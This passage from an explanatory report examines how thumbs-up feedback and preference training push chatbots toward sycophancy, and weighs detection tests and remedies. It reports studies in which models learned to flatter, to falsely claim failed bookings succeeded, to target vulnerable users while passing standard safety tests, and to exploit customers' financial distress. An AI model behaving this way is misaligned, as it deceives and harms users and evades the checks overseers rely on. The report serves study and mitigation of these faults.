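Prelec and colleagues found a partial solution: ask people to predict how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who correctly said no expected to be in the minority. "No" was therefore more popular than predicted. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, this method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

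The method might also expose some flattering falsehoods, if enough users know the facts and expect others to be fooled. But a thumbs-up contains no prediction about other users, so a developer would have to collect one separately. The method depends on people reasoning sensibly about how others will vote, and it can't correct an error when the evidence available to everyone is misleading. Prelec and colleagues did not test it on chatbot answers.

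### What the developer has to add

Methods that combine people's labels without checking any of them need assumptions about the people or the material. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) notes that such models can have two rival solutions, and chooses between them by ruling out adversarial raters. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) requires people to label more than half of the texts correctly. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) explains that even the widely used Dawid–Skene model, which estimates how often each person makes each kind of mistake, needs extra conditions to guarantee a unique solution. Ilagan had to assume that most of the chatbot's messages were safe.

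It's often reasonable to assume that most people can recognise a picture of a dog, or that trolls are a minority. But if the developer wants to know whether most users mistake flattery for a good answer, assuming that most of them judge correctly rules out that possibility from the start.

The alternative is to obtain some trusted labels. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that a small number can be enough, even when most raters are unreliable and work together to deceive. Each rater judges a random selection of items, and the person running the project also rates a few. Their method builds on the following idea:

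1. Group raters who rank items in similar ways. If a share α of raters are reliable, they should form one large group, and there is room for at most 1/α separate groups of that size.
2. Compare each large group's ratings with those of the person running the project.
3. Keep the group that agrees best.

Two raters will seldom have judged the same items, so the method first estimates the missing ratings from patterns across the whole collection.

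The number of items that the person in charge must rate doesn't increase with the number of raters, but it roughly quadruples when the permitted error is halved. A smaller reliable group mainly creates more work for the raters. If the reliable fraction, α, halves, the proof requires eight times as many ratings from each rater, although Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that fewer would be enough.

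In the second case α is 0.3, so there could be at most three large groups. A small set of trusted comparisons could show that the 300 discerning users are the better judges, and keeping only their votes would raise the accurate answer's share from 40% to 75%. A filter that removes users who disagree with the majority would have removed these 300.

Charikar and colleagues extend this approach to other kinds of data. When less than half of the data is good, an algorithm can often produce a short list of estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth. A few verified examples then show which to choose, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But the chosen estimate can't be better than the best one on the list, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough estimates.

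These proofs rely on assumptions that ordinary chatbot feedback doesn't meet. They assume that items are assigned to raters at random, but chatbot users choose their own questions. The trusted labels must also come from someone who doesn't share the users' bias, because Steinhardt and colleagues count a rater as reliable if their ratings broadly agree with that person's. If that person likes flattery too, the method will select the users who like it.

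Filtering also requires a reliable group of users to keep. Suppose all 1,000 users choose the flattering answer 60% of the time. The vote is the same as in the second case, but removing users can't improve it, because they are all equally biased. The developer could still detect the error with trusted labels, but would have to use them to correct the scores directly.

### Could raters' working conditions create a shared bias?

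Most discussion of sycophancy concerns people who like agreement. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose another source of bias. They suggest that prolonged stress leads the paid workers who compare chatbot answers to prefer those that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The work itself could cause this stress if many prompts concern abuse or self-harm. Workers could also carry it over from other tasks, such as labelling violent material for the same contractor.

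In their argument, if a share f of ratings come from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the average preference shifts by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the shift is three points, which turns an even split into 53% to 47%. The comforting answer then gains 0.12 points of reward. At a beta of 5, a model that had been equally likely to give either answer would give the comforting one about 65% of the time.

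Averaging does not remove this shift, even if the raters' judgements are independent. Correlation between raters causes a different problem by making a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a formula from survey research. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The developer would then measure an already biased preference less precisely.

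The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no data. The numbers above are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who compare chatbot answers. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have described disturbing material, high workloads and little support. Similar conditions may plausibly affect preference ratings, but nobody has shown this yet.

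The proposed audit would give chatbots 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases. Researchers would measure features such as how soon an answer offers validation and how much validation it gives before suggesting practical help. If the hypothesis is right, these features will be strongest when the user is distressed. A pilot study would compare three training stages of Tülu 3.

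Even if the pattern appeared, strained raters might not have caused it. A company might have made its chatbot comforting on purpose, or the style might have come from other training data, which in Tülu 3's case included example answers and preference ratings from GPT-4o. To test the cause, researchers would need raters' histories or a controlled experiment. The hypothesis would be weaker if raters' choices stayed stable over time once researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

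Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also identify a problem with testing that applies to users' ratings. Developers often check a reward model against ratings held out from its training. If the same population supplied both the training and held-out ratings, a model that reproduces that population's bias will look accurate. In the second case, a reward model that always preferred flattery would match 60% of the held-out votes. If the developer applied the crowd-based filter to both sets, the match would rise to 75%, and the filter would seem to have worked.

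### Can most users be wrong about what they want?

One objection to calling the majority's preference an error is that a chatbot exists to serve its users, so whatever most of them choose is right by definition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask "whose preferences, in what state, define alignment?" The answer depends partly on what users are judging.

The jury theorem assumes that one answer is correct regardless of how people vote, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some judgements of taste may have no correct answer. If most users prefer short replies or a cheerful tone, a developer has no grounds for calling them mistaken. The objection holds for such preferences, and a majority vote might be unfair only to users with different tastes.

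A majority's preference doesn't settle questions of fact. Antibiotics don't cure colds, no matter how many users prefer an answer that says they do. People who ask about this generally want to know the truth, so a pleasing falsehood doesn't give them what they want. They approve of the answer because they think it is true, and would withdraw their approval if they learned it was false.

Advice is harder to classify, because what people like in the moment can differ from what they would think with the relevant facts and time to reflect. Someone might give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that praises their business plan, then lose their savings and wish it had pointed out the flaws. Both reactions are the user's own, so a developer who gives weight to the later one isn't simply overruling the user. A rating collected straight after the answer records only the first.

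The rating also doesn't show which question the user was answering. A thumbs-up can mean that the user thought the answer was correct, found it useful, or felt better after reading it. The encyclopedia describes a similar ambiguity in presidential elections, where voters may be choosing the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

Users' considered judgement, meaning what they would conclude on reflection, can serve as a standard of correctness even if we don't settle whether objective moral facts exist. Jury theorems require only that the correct answer doesn't depend on the voting process. Considered judgement can meet this condition, although it is much harder to observe than a click.

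That difficulty gives the objection some force, because a developer could present its own opinions as what users would want on reflection. The encyclopedia describes a similar worry about government by the most competent citizens. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people excluded could rightly object. A developer who kept 300 users' votes and discarded those of 700 would owe the 700 a similar justification, even though training a chatbot isn't governing a country. The developer could point to errors that anyone can check on factual questions, but such proof is rarely available for questions like how to handle a quarrel with a spouse, so the case for overriding the majority is weaker there.

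## Why is gradual flattery harder to notice than an attack?

Even if developers can't filter a shared taste for flattery out of the ratings, they might still notice its effects in the finished chatbot. When users attacked Tay, Microsoft saw within a day that something was wrong. Flattery may take longer to notice because a flattering answer can look reasonable on its own, the people who receive it are pleased, and the usual measures of success go up. If the change is spread over many updates, each step may also be too small to fail a test. The evidence supports some of these reasons better than others.

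### One answer at a time

Anyone who reads a call for genocide can tell what is wrong with it. But when a chatbot calls a business plan promising, a reader can't recognize this as flattery without knowing whether the plan is any good, or how the chatbot would have answered someone who disliked the plan.

Developers therefore often test for sycophancy by comparing answers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a test that starts with a question from a real conversation, such as what the chatbot thinks of UFO sightings. xAI then creates two versions, one from a user who believes in aliens and one from a user who doesn't. Grok 4.20 gave substantially different answers to 35% of such pairs, and to 38% in a mode that uses several agents at once. Either answer might have seemed fine to someone who hadn't seen the other. The figure isn't a pure measure of flattery, because a chatbot can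 adjust its emphasis to suit the reader without endorsing anything false.

xAI also used a factual test in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4.20 changed its answer 4% of the time, down from 7% for the older Grok 4. On the paired conversations it had barely improved on Grok 4's 36%. A developer who ran only the factual test would have thought the problem nearly solved.

Even people who have used both a sycophantic chatbot and an ordinary one can miss the difference. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 undergraduates tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with each kind of chatbot. With the ordinary chatbot, they closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully repaired program's. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed only 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet their ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness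 and reliability did not differ significantly.

When the researchers asked, half the students said they had noticed no differences between the chatbots. Five mentioned things like tone or formatting, and only seven described anything resembling sycophancy. Some who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed the way they had asked their questions. The study was small, and because the students worked on a different program with each chatbot, they never saw both chatbots answer the same question.

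Some users devise their own tests for flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Users had put the same question to another company's chatbot, reworded it to see if the answer changed, or deliberately proposed a bad business idea. They could spot openings like "Absolutely phenomenal question" without such tests, so lavish praise is easier to recognise than undeserved agreement. Comparing versions from memory was less reliable. One user remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and later ones as too agreeable, although OpenAI withdrew the April update for flattery.

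A planted fault, such as the insecure code in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, can be just as hard to recognise from one answer as flattery is. So the difficulty depends on what the chatbot writes, not on whether anyone meant harm.

### When nobody complains

Tay's victims had good reason to object, but the people who wrote to Sam Altman in March 2025 were delighted with ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to recognise enthusiastic letters as a warning. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

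The best evidence that people approve of potentially harmful conversations comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations without reading users' text. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which the person handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. The most common severe problem was a severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

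In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, but a rating given during the conversation can't reflect regret that comes afterwards. The study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

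Some users do complain about flattery. Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 9% of the discussions they collected expressed serious concern about sycophancy. They got that figure by counting words in posts found by searching for terms related to flattery, so it can't be applied to ChatGPT's users as a whole. Other people in the same discussions, especially those dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the chatbot's affirmation. Complaints can reveal a problem, but they come from people who have noticed it, and someone the chatbot has convinced of their own brilliance is unlikely to complain.

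### When the figures look good

An attack that makes answers worse for honest users should lower their ratings, which would warn the developer. Flattery can raise them instead, as it did when the HH version of GPT-4o won OpenAI's A/B test and when Meta trained on hearts and got 28% more of them.

Another example comes from November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the company quietly gave early builds of the model to a growing share of users for two weeks. In blind comparisons, users preferred it to the previous model 64.78% of the time. It also took first place on the public ranking LM Arena. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, gives sycophancy rates on the factual test with misleading suggestions: 7% for Grok 4, 19% for Grok 4.1 when it reasons before answering, and 23% when it doesn't.

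The figures show that approval and sycophancy can rise together, but not that users were rewarding sycophancy, since they may have preferred Grok 4.1 for its writing or its sympathetic tone. xAI had measured the increase in sycophancy and released the model anyway. It later tested how often its models validated users' persistent delusions, and found rates of 4% for Grok 4, 8% for Grok 4.1 and 2% for Grok 4.20. It linked the drop in Grok 4.20 to better training against sycophancy.

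Approval doesn't always rise with flattery. In experiments by Naveed and Fain, users gave similar ratings when the chatbot flattered them more, but they found the accurate version less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Approval might therefore stay flat while a chatbot gets worse, then fall when the developer tries to fix it. Checking users' work might not have revealed the problem either, because the emails they completed using each version were of similar quality.

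### Twenty small steps

Developers often compare a new version of a chatbot with the version it will replace. Suppose a chatbot endorses users' false beliefs 30% of the time, and each update raises that rate by one percentage point. The developer rejects any update that raises the rate by more than two points over the previous version.

| Update | Answers that endorse the false belief | Change from the last version | Change from the original |
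|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | 31% | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 32% | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | 33% | +1 | +3 |
| 20 | 50% | +1 | +20 |

All twenty updates pass, and the chatbot ends up endorsing half of the false beliefs it encounters. If the developer had applied the same two-point limit to the total change from the original, the third update would have failed.

This kind of drift doesn't have to take long. Twenty updates would take four years at the rate of five major updates a year that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, but just over four days at Cursor's fastest rate of one every five hours.

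Medical researchers call the same problem bio-creep. It can arise when they check only that each new drug isn't much worse than the last approved one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software that changes after approval. They tracked how often the software correctly identified sick people and how often it correctly cleared healthy ones, and they allowed either measure to fall by up to five points if the other improved.

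Each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each version only with the last approved one let both measures fall well below their original levels. Policies that compared each version with every version approved so far limited the decline.

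Comparing new versions only with the original also has a weakness. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds, then alternately declined and improved. Checking only against the original worked about as badly as approving everything, because the software could lose most of its gains and still pass. If a developer reduced a chatbot's endorsement of false beliefs from 30% to 10%, a rule allowing a rise of two points above the original would let it climb to 32%. Also comparing each new version with the best earlier one would prevent this.

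### How much data does a small change need?

Small changes are harder to distinguish from chance. If p is the share of answers that show a fault and d is the change the developer wants to detect, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly:

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

That number gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes the fault initially appears in 30% of answers.

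| Change to detect | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 80 |
| 10 points | about 340 |
| 2 points | about 8,400 |
| 1 point | about 34,000 |
| 0.1 points | about 3.4 million |

Halving the size of a change quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. In the example of twenty updates, detecting any one step would take about 34,000 answers from each version, while detecting the total change would take about 80 from the original and 80 from the last. Comparing each new version with the original is therefore safer and needs fewer answers, provided the developer uses the same questions and the same standard each time.

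A person or a program also has to decide which answers are sycophantic. Suppose an automated judge recognises 60% of the sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A true rise from 30% to 31% would then appear as a rise from 25% to 25.5%. Detecting it would take about 120,000 answers from each version, which is still a small number for a service as large as ChatGPT.

OpenAI had plenty of data when it tested HH, but the company later wrote that its A/B tests lacked "the right signals" to show how sycophantic the model was. xAI's two tests show how much the choice of measure matters, since one found progress from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 and the other found almost none.

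### Abrupt flattery and slow attacks

HH, the best-known case of flattery, was an abrupt change that users objected to at once, so it isn't an example of a slow change that nobody notices. GG, the milder March version that OpenAI restored afterwards, is a better example of flattery that lasted. Poor detection may explain why OpenAI released GG, but it doesn't fully explain why OpenAI kept it, because by then the company knew about the flattery. The published accounts don't include sycophancy scores for successive versions of GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether GG came at the end of a gradual rise or was a sudden change.

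Conversations with Claude provide some evidence of a slower trend. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The increase coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the people giving feedback may have changed, or begun to trust Claude with more personal matters. The researchers could see the trend only because they applied one set of definitions to a whole year of conversations, and they still couldn't identify its cause.

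Feedback can therefore change a chatbot quickly or slowly, whether or not the users are hostile. Tay's attackers were hostile and worked fast, but the honest users who favoured HH also caused an abrupt change. A hostile group could also work slowly by spreading false ratings over many batches, so that no single update changed much. Hillel and colleagues note that developers repeatedly retrain models on new batches of feedback, but their main experiments didn't test an attack spread out in this way. A developer who compares each new version only with the previous one would be vulnerable to such an attack for the same reason they would be vulnerable to honest drift.

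### Harm aimed at a few users

A chatbot could also become harmful to a small group while its average behaviour hardly changed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how this might happen in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which was published before the trouble with GPT-4o. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10.

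In each round, the team treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these with KTO, the method used in the main *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, then repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. The conversations covered four kinds of task:

- **Therapy-like talk:** users wanted support for behaviour such as gambling, theft or drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.
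- **Booking:** a tool for buying tickets or reserving rooms always failed, and the model learned to claim success or discourage the user from booking.
- **Advice about actions:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Political questions:** the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

In these first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that could reward harmful behaviour. The model seldom behaved that way at the start, except in some of the advice conversations, but the behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The team found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

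The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the vulnerable users from notes about their character, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

The model could also identify vulnerable users from less obvious clues. In further tests, where half the users were vulnerable, it learned to use their favourite colour when that was the only difference in the notes. When users' opening messages were identical, the only clues were in the rest of the conversation, and the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

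The chatbot behaves as if it had a backdoor, though nobody planted one, and gives harmful answers only when certain clues appear. If 2% of users receive harmful answers every time, only about 2% of a random sample of conversations will be harmful. A standard test may produce no harmful answers, because its questions lack those clues. Williams and colleagues found that their training often left scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, even when every user had rewarded harm. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as before training.

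### Remedies that hid the problem

The team first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model was getting safer.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training, using a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of these methods was consistently best.

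In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to raise doubts about the trip or event so that the user might give up on booking. The filter often missed this, even though its input showed that the tool had failed and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive. In the therapy-like and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

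When researchers let one trained model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Its reasoning also quite often showed a willingness to manipulate people for their supposed benefit, which might alert a developer. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The simulation was artificial in several ways. Language models stood in for people throughout, the booking tool failed every time, and users in the advice task always had a good experience after doing the harmful thing. Williams and colleagues argue that training could still produce targeted harm if even a small minority of real users behaved like the vulnerable simulated users.

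### What later work adds

*Who's in Charge?* partly supports that assumption. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the potential for harm was generally greater when users were more vulnerable. Together with the extra thumbs up, this suggests that training on such ratings could reward harmful behaviour towards a minority. But the study did not train a model on these conversations, so it can't show that Claude learned to target anyone.

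A newer experiment shows that models can use a person's vulnerability against them without any special training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant. One simulated airline customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund every time. When it had hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

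Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or financial strain in this way. Among the nine open models, the rate was 10.4 percentage points higher for customers who mentioned financial strain than for those who said money was no problem. But customers who admitted to knowing little were slightly less likely to face such pressure than those who claimed some knowledge. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the company's goal. The instructions came from the company deploying the assistant, so the experiment confirms that many models can exploit a vulnerability but doesn't test whether user feedback teaches them to do it.

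Jiang and colleagues also tested whether judges could recognise such manipulation from the conversation. Language models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Williams and colleagues had similar trouble using GPT-4o-mini as a filter. Detectors trained on labelled examples reached 79% from the assistant's reply alone, so a single answer can contain more evidence of manipulation than an untrained judge recognises. The detectors' accuracy fell when the customer had a kind of vulnerability missing from the training examples.

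## What can correct a bias in honest feedback?

A chatbot's bias toward flattery enters through people's ratings, grows during training, and reaches the public when the company releases the chatbot, so a remedy can act at any of these points. Some remedies cost far more than a thumbs-up button, and others make the chatbot less pleasant to use. Several of the most sensible remedies have no known direct test.

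### Asking other people, or asking something else

The simplest change is to have somebody other than the user judge the answer. Suppose a question rests on a misconception that everyone who asks it holds, but only 20% of the public does. Suppose also that believers choose the answer that agrees with the misconception 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. Users would then favour agreement by 80% to 20%, while raters drawn at random from the public would favour the correction by 60% to 40%.

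This is the reasoning behind Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture that independent raters produce less sycophantic chatbots. But it addresses only the bias from raters who share the user's mistake. If people who knew better still chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time because it seemed kinder, independent raters would favour it too, by 60% to 40%. Independent raters also cost money. And because they know less about the user's life, they can look up a claim about antibiotics but can't tell whether advice about a difficult boss suits that boss.

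A developer could also ask people whether an answer is accurate instead of whether they like it. Specific questions helped Ibrahim and colleagues see that their sycophantic chatbot had an advantage in emotional support but not in practical advice, which a single thumbs-up would not have shown. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery also raised people's trust in a chatbot's competence, so it can bias their answers about accuracy too. Raters need time and sources to check what they read, and users who seldom click a heart are unlikely to do that work unpaid.

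Asking for feedback after people know the consequences would correct some of this bias. Cursor already does something similar when it checks whether its model's edits survive in a programmer's code. For a chatbot, this could mean asking a user a month later how their business plan turned out. No experiment has been found that trains one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on later ones.

Asking users for feedback later may not be enough, because users in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues kept finding the sycophantic chatbot more helpful. Later feedback helps only if people learn that the advice was bad, and often they can't. Someone who never apologised to a friend, for example, doesn't find out what an apology would have done. Outcomes also depend on luck, many users won't reply, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the others do.

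The method that Prelec and colleagues published in 2017 picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted, and it can be used as soon as the ratings are in. Suppose 60% of users prefer a flattering answer, but users on average expect 75% to prefer it. The accurate answer gets 40% of the votes when users expected it to get only 25%, so the method selects it. If users expected only 55% to prefer the flattering answer, the method would select that one instead. Every rating also needs a second, slightly odd question, which asks users to predict how others will vote.

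### Giving approval less weight

Developers can keep collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but give them less weight. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), which classifies forms of sycophancy, recommends this for rewards tied to user satisfaction when they conflict with appropriate correction. If a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but two points lower on users' ratings, it scores higher overall only if the ratings carry less than a third of the total weight.

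The safe weight on approval will vary by subject, since people mind being corrected about a recipe less than about their marriage. In Meta's experiment with hearts, a smaller weight reduced the damage to helpfulness but didn't eliminate it. Reducing the weight only where approval and accuracy conflict would be better, but the developer would need to know which answers were accurate.

Giving thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings less weight in training also discards useful information. Even when explaining what had gone wrong with GPT-4o, OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually indicates a problem. The lower weight also achieves little if the company later chooses between finished versions by their popularity, as OpenAI did when it picked HH.

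### Are complaints worth more than praise?

OpenAI's remark suggests keeping the complaints and ignoring the praise. Quan Cheng's *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes a general case for this. When people say which of two answers is better, they weigh accuracy, tone, length and much else, and their choice doesn't record which of these decided it. A model can easily learn from such choices to agree with the user. Errors are more definite. A rule against saying that Paris is the capital of Germany, for example, never needs to be relaxed, whoever is asking. Each such rule permanently removes some bad answers, so in Cheng's view the remaining answers should eventually all be acceptable.

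The paper reports no new experiments, but it cites work in which models learned mathematics only from penalties for wrong solutions and did as well as models trained by standard reinforcement learning. In practice, complaints have also helped models fix faults in their answers that they would otherwise have missed.

The result on maths problems doesn't transfer easily to users, though. In those experiments, a checker identified the wrong solutions, whereas users sometimes object to correct answers, and those complaints are as biased as praise for a false answer. When users compare two answers, praise and complaint can't be separated, because choosing one answer means rejecting the other. The paper counts KTO in favour of its argument, but models trained with KTO learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

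Prohibitions also do little to define what a good answer contains. A chatbot could obey rules against falsehood and flattery by replying "I can't be sure" to everything. Quan Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to capture in negative rules, and would keep preference training for them. Flattery is also hardest to distinguish from politeness in those areas.

It is safer to use complaints as leads to investigate than as training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any error in the same place, and whether it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on both checks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If somebody verifies the flags first, a mistaken complaint does no harm in this test, but training on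 it would push the model towards the user's error.

### Written principles and AI judges

A developer can also take users out of the process. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and AI judgements replace many of the human ones. Shapira and colleagues see their theory as support for such methods, because rules don't inherit raters' biases. They point out that when a program checks answers, a reward for a wrong answer is a fault in the program that somebody can repair. A reward model that favours flattery may have no fault to repair, because it may accurately reflect what people preferred.

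The evidence that training a model on principles reduces sycophancy is weaker than the argument for doing so. Quan Cheng, citing the 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, writes that Claude, which Anthropic trained largely in this way, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. But in that study Claude 1.3 nearly always gave way when challenged, and the reward model behind Claude 2 tended to score polished falsehoods highly, even though it was trained partly on AI judgements. Anthropic also still uses human preferences. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the company hires workers for "preference selection".

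AI judges also have biases, which come from human text, human ratings or their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made a model slightly more sycophantic just by instructing an automated judge to value qualities such as empathy and social harmony. Replacing users with a judge therefore replaces one bias with another, but a developer can inspect and rewrite the judge's instructions.

Bias is hardest to correct in feedback on advice, because questions such as how to settle a quarrel between sisters have no known correct answer. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that remedies have typically relied on training examples that do have known correct answers, and calls flattering advice underexplored. It proposes a method that draws on a range of preferences instead of a single standard.

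### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact correction that changes the reward but not the ratings. Whenever a user has revealed a false belief and the answer endorses it, the developer subtracts a penalty, λ, from the answer's score. This is meant to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start, while changing as little else as possible.

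The right penalty is easy to derive if all agreeing answers to a prompt have the same reward, *a*, and all corrections have the same reward, *c*. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by the ratio of the two groups' weights. With the penalty, this ratio is:

exp(beta × (*a* − λ)) ÷ exp(beta × *c*) = exp(beta × (*a* − *c* − λ))

The odds stay the same if the ratio is 1, which requires the exponent to be zero. So λ = *a* − *c*, the reward gap. If corrections already score higher, no penalty is needed and λ is zero.

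When 60% of raters prefer agreement and 40% prefer the correction, the gap is 0.405. The table shows how different penalties affect a model that agrees 30% of the time before training.

| Penalty | Agreement at beta 1 | At beta 5 | At beta 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 54% | 77% |
| 0.405 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 14% | 6% |

Real rewards vary within each group, and then the penalty depends on the strength of optimisation:

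λ = (1 ÷ beta) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of corrections)

Again, λ is zero if this is negative. The average gap can be a poor guide to λ. In the example with nine tactful agreeing answers to every absurd one, the average gap is slightly below zero, yet the required penalty is 0.30 at a beta of 1 and 0.39 at a beta of 10. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average across prompts.

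They prove that, of all the models that meet this condition, theirs stays closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. They don't test whether it keeps more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder penalty would, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

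The penalty also leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before preference training. The three open models that Yang and colleagues tested were about as sycophantic before that training as after it. A developer who wanted less sycophancy would have to choose a larger penalty and give up the guarantee of minimal change.

In practice, the main difficulty is detecting agreement with a false belief. The developer needs to know that the user's belief is false, or the penalty will teach the chatbot to contradict people who are right. The developer also needs a detector, such as another language model or a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activity, to decide whether each answer endorses the belief. Shapira and colleagues warn that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality, and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

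In an invented example, suppose a detector always misses 40% of the ways in which the model agrees, and wrongly flags 10% of its corrections. With a penalty of 0.405 and a beta of 10, agreement would still rise from 30% to 92%, only slightly less than the 96% without a penalty, because the model would shift towards the kinds of agreement that the detector misses.

### Tests that can stop a release

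A company can still decline to release a model after training it. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

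Some OpenAI testers thought HH felt off, and under the new rules their opinion could have outweighed users' approval. Expert judgement has drawbacks too. A few employees may be enforcing their own taste, and a feeling is harder to defend in a meeting than a test score. Volunteers who sign up for early access may be enthusiasts, so relying on their opinions could repeat the error of the A/B test.

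A test also needs a limit that the company is willing to enforce. xAI measured a sharp rise in sycophancy in Grok 4.1 and released the model anyway. OpenAI has since made some tests binding, but for another purpose. It required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company, mainly because of what the model could do in cyberattacks.

Monitoring after release can catch what the tests missed if it measures something other than approval. For example, OpenAI counted sycophantic answers in live tests of GPT-5, and Anthropic searched Claude conversations for potential harm. However, monitoring finds a problem only after some people have encountered it. A company that scans private conversations for signs of distress must also decide what to do when it finds them.

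### What recent models score

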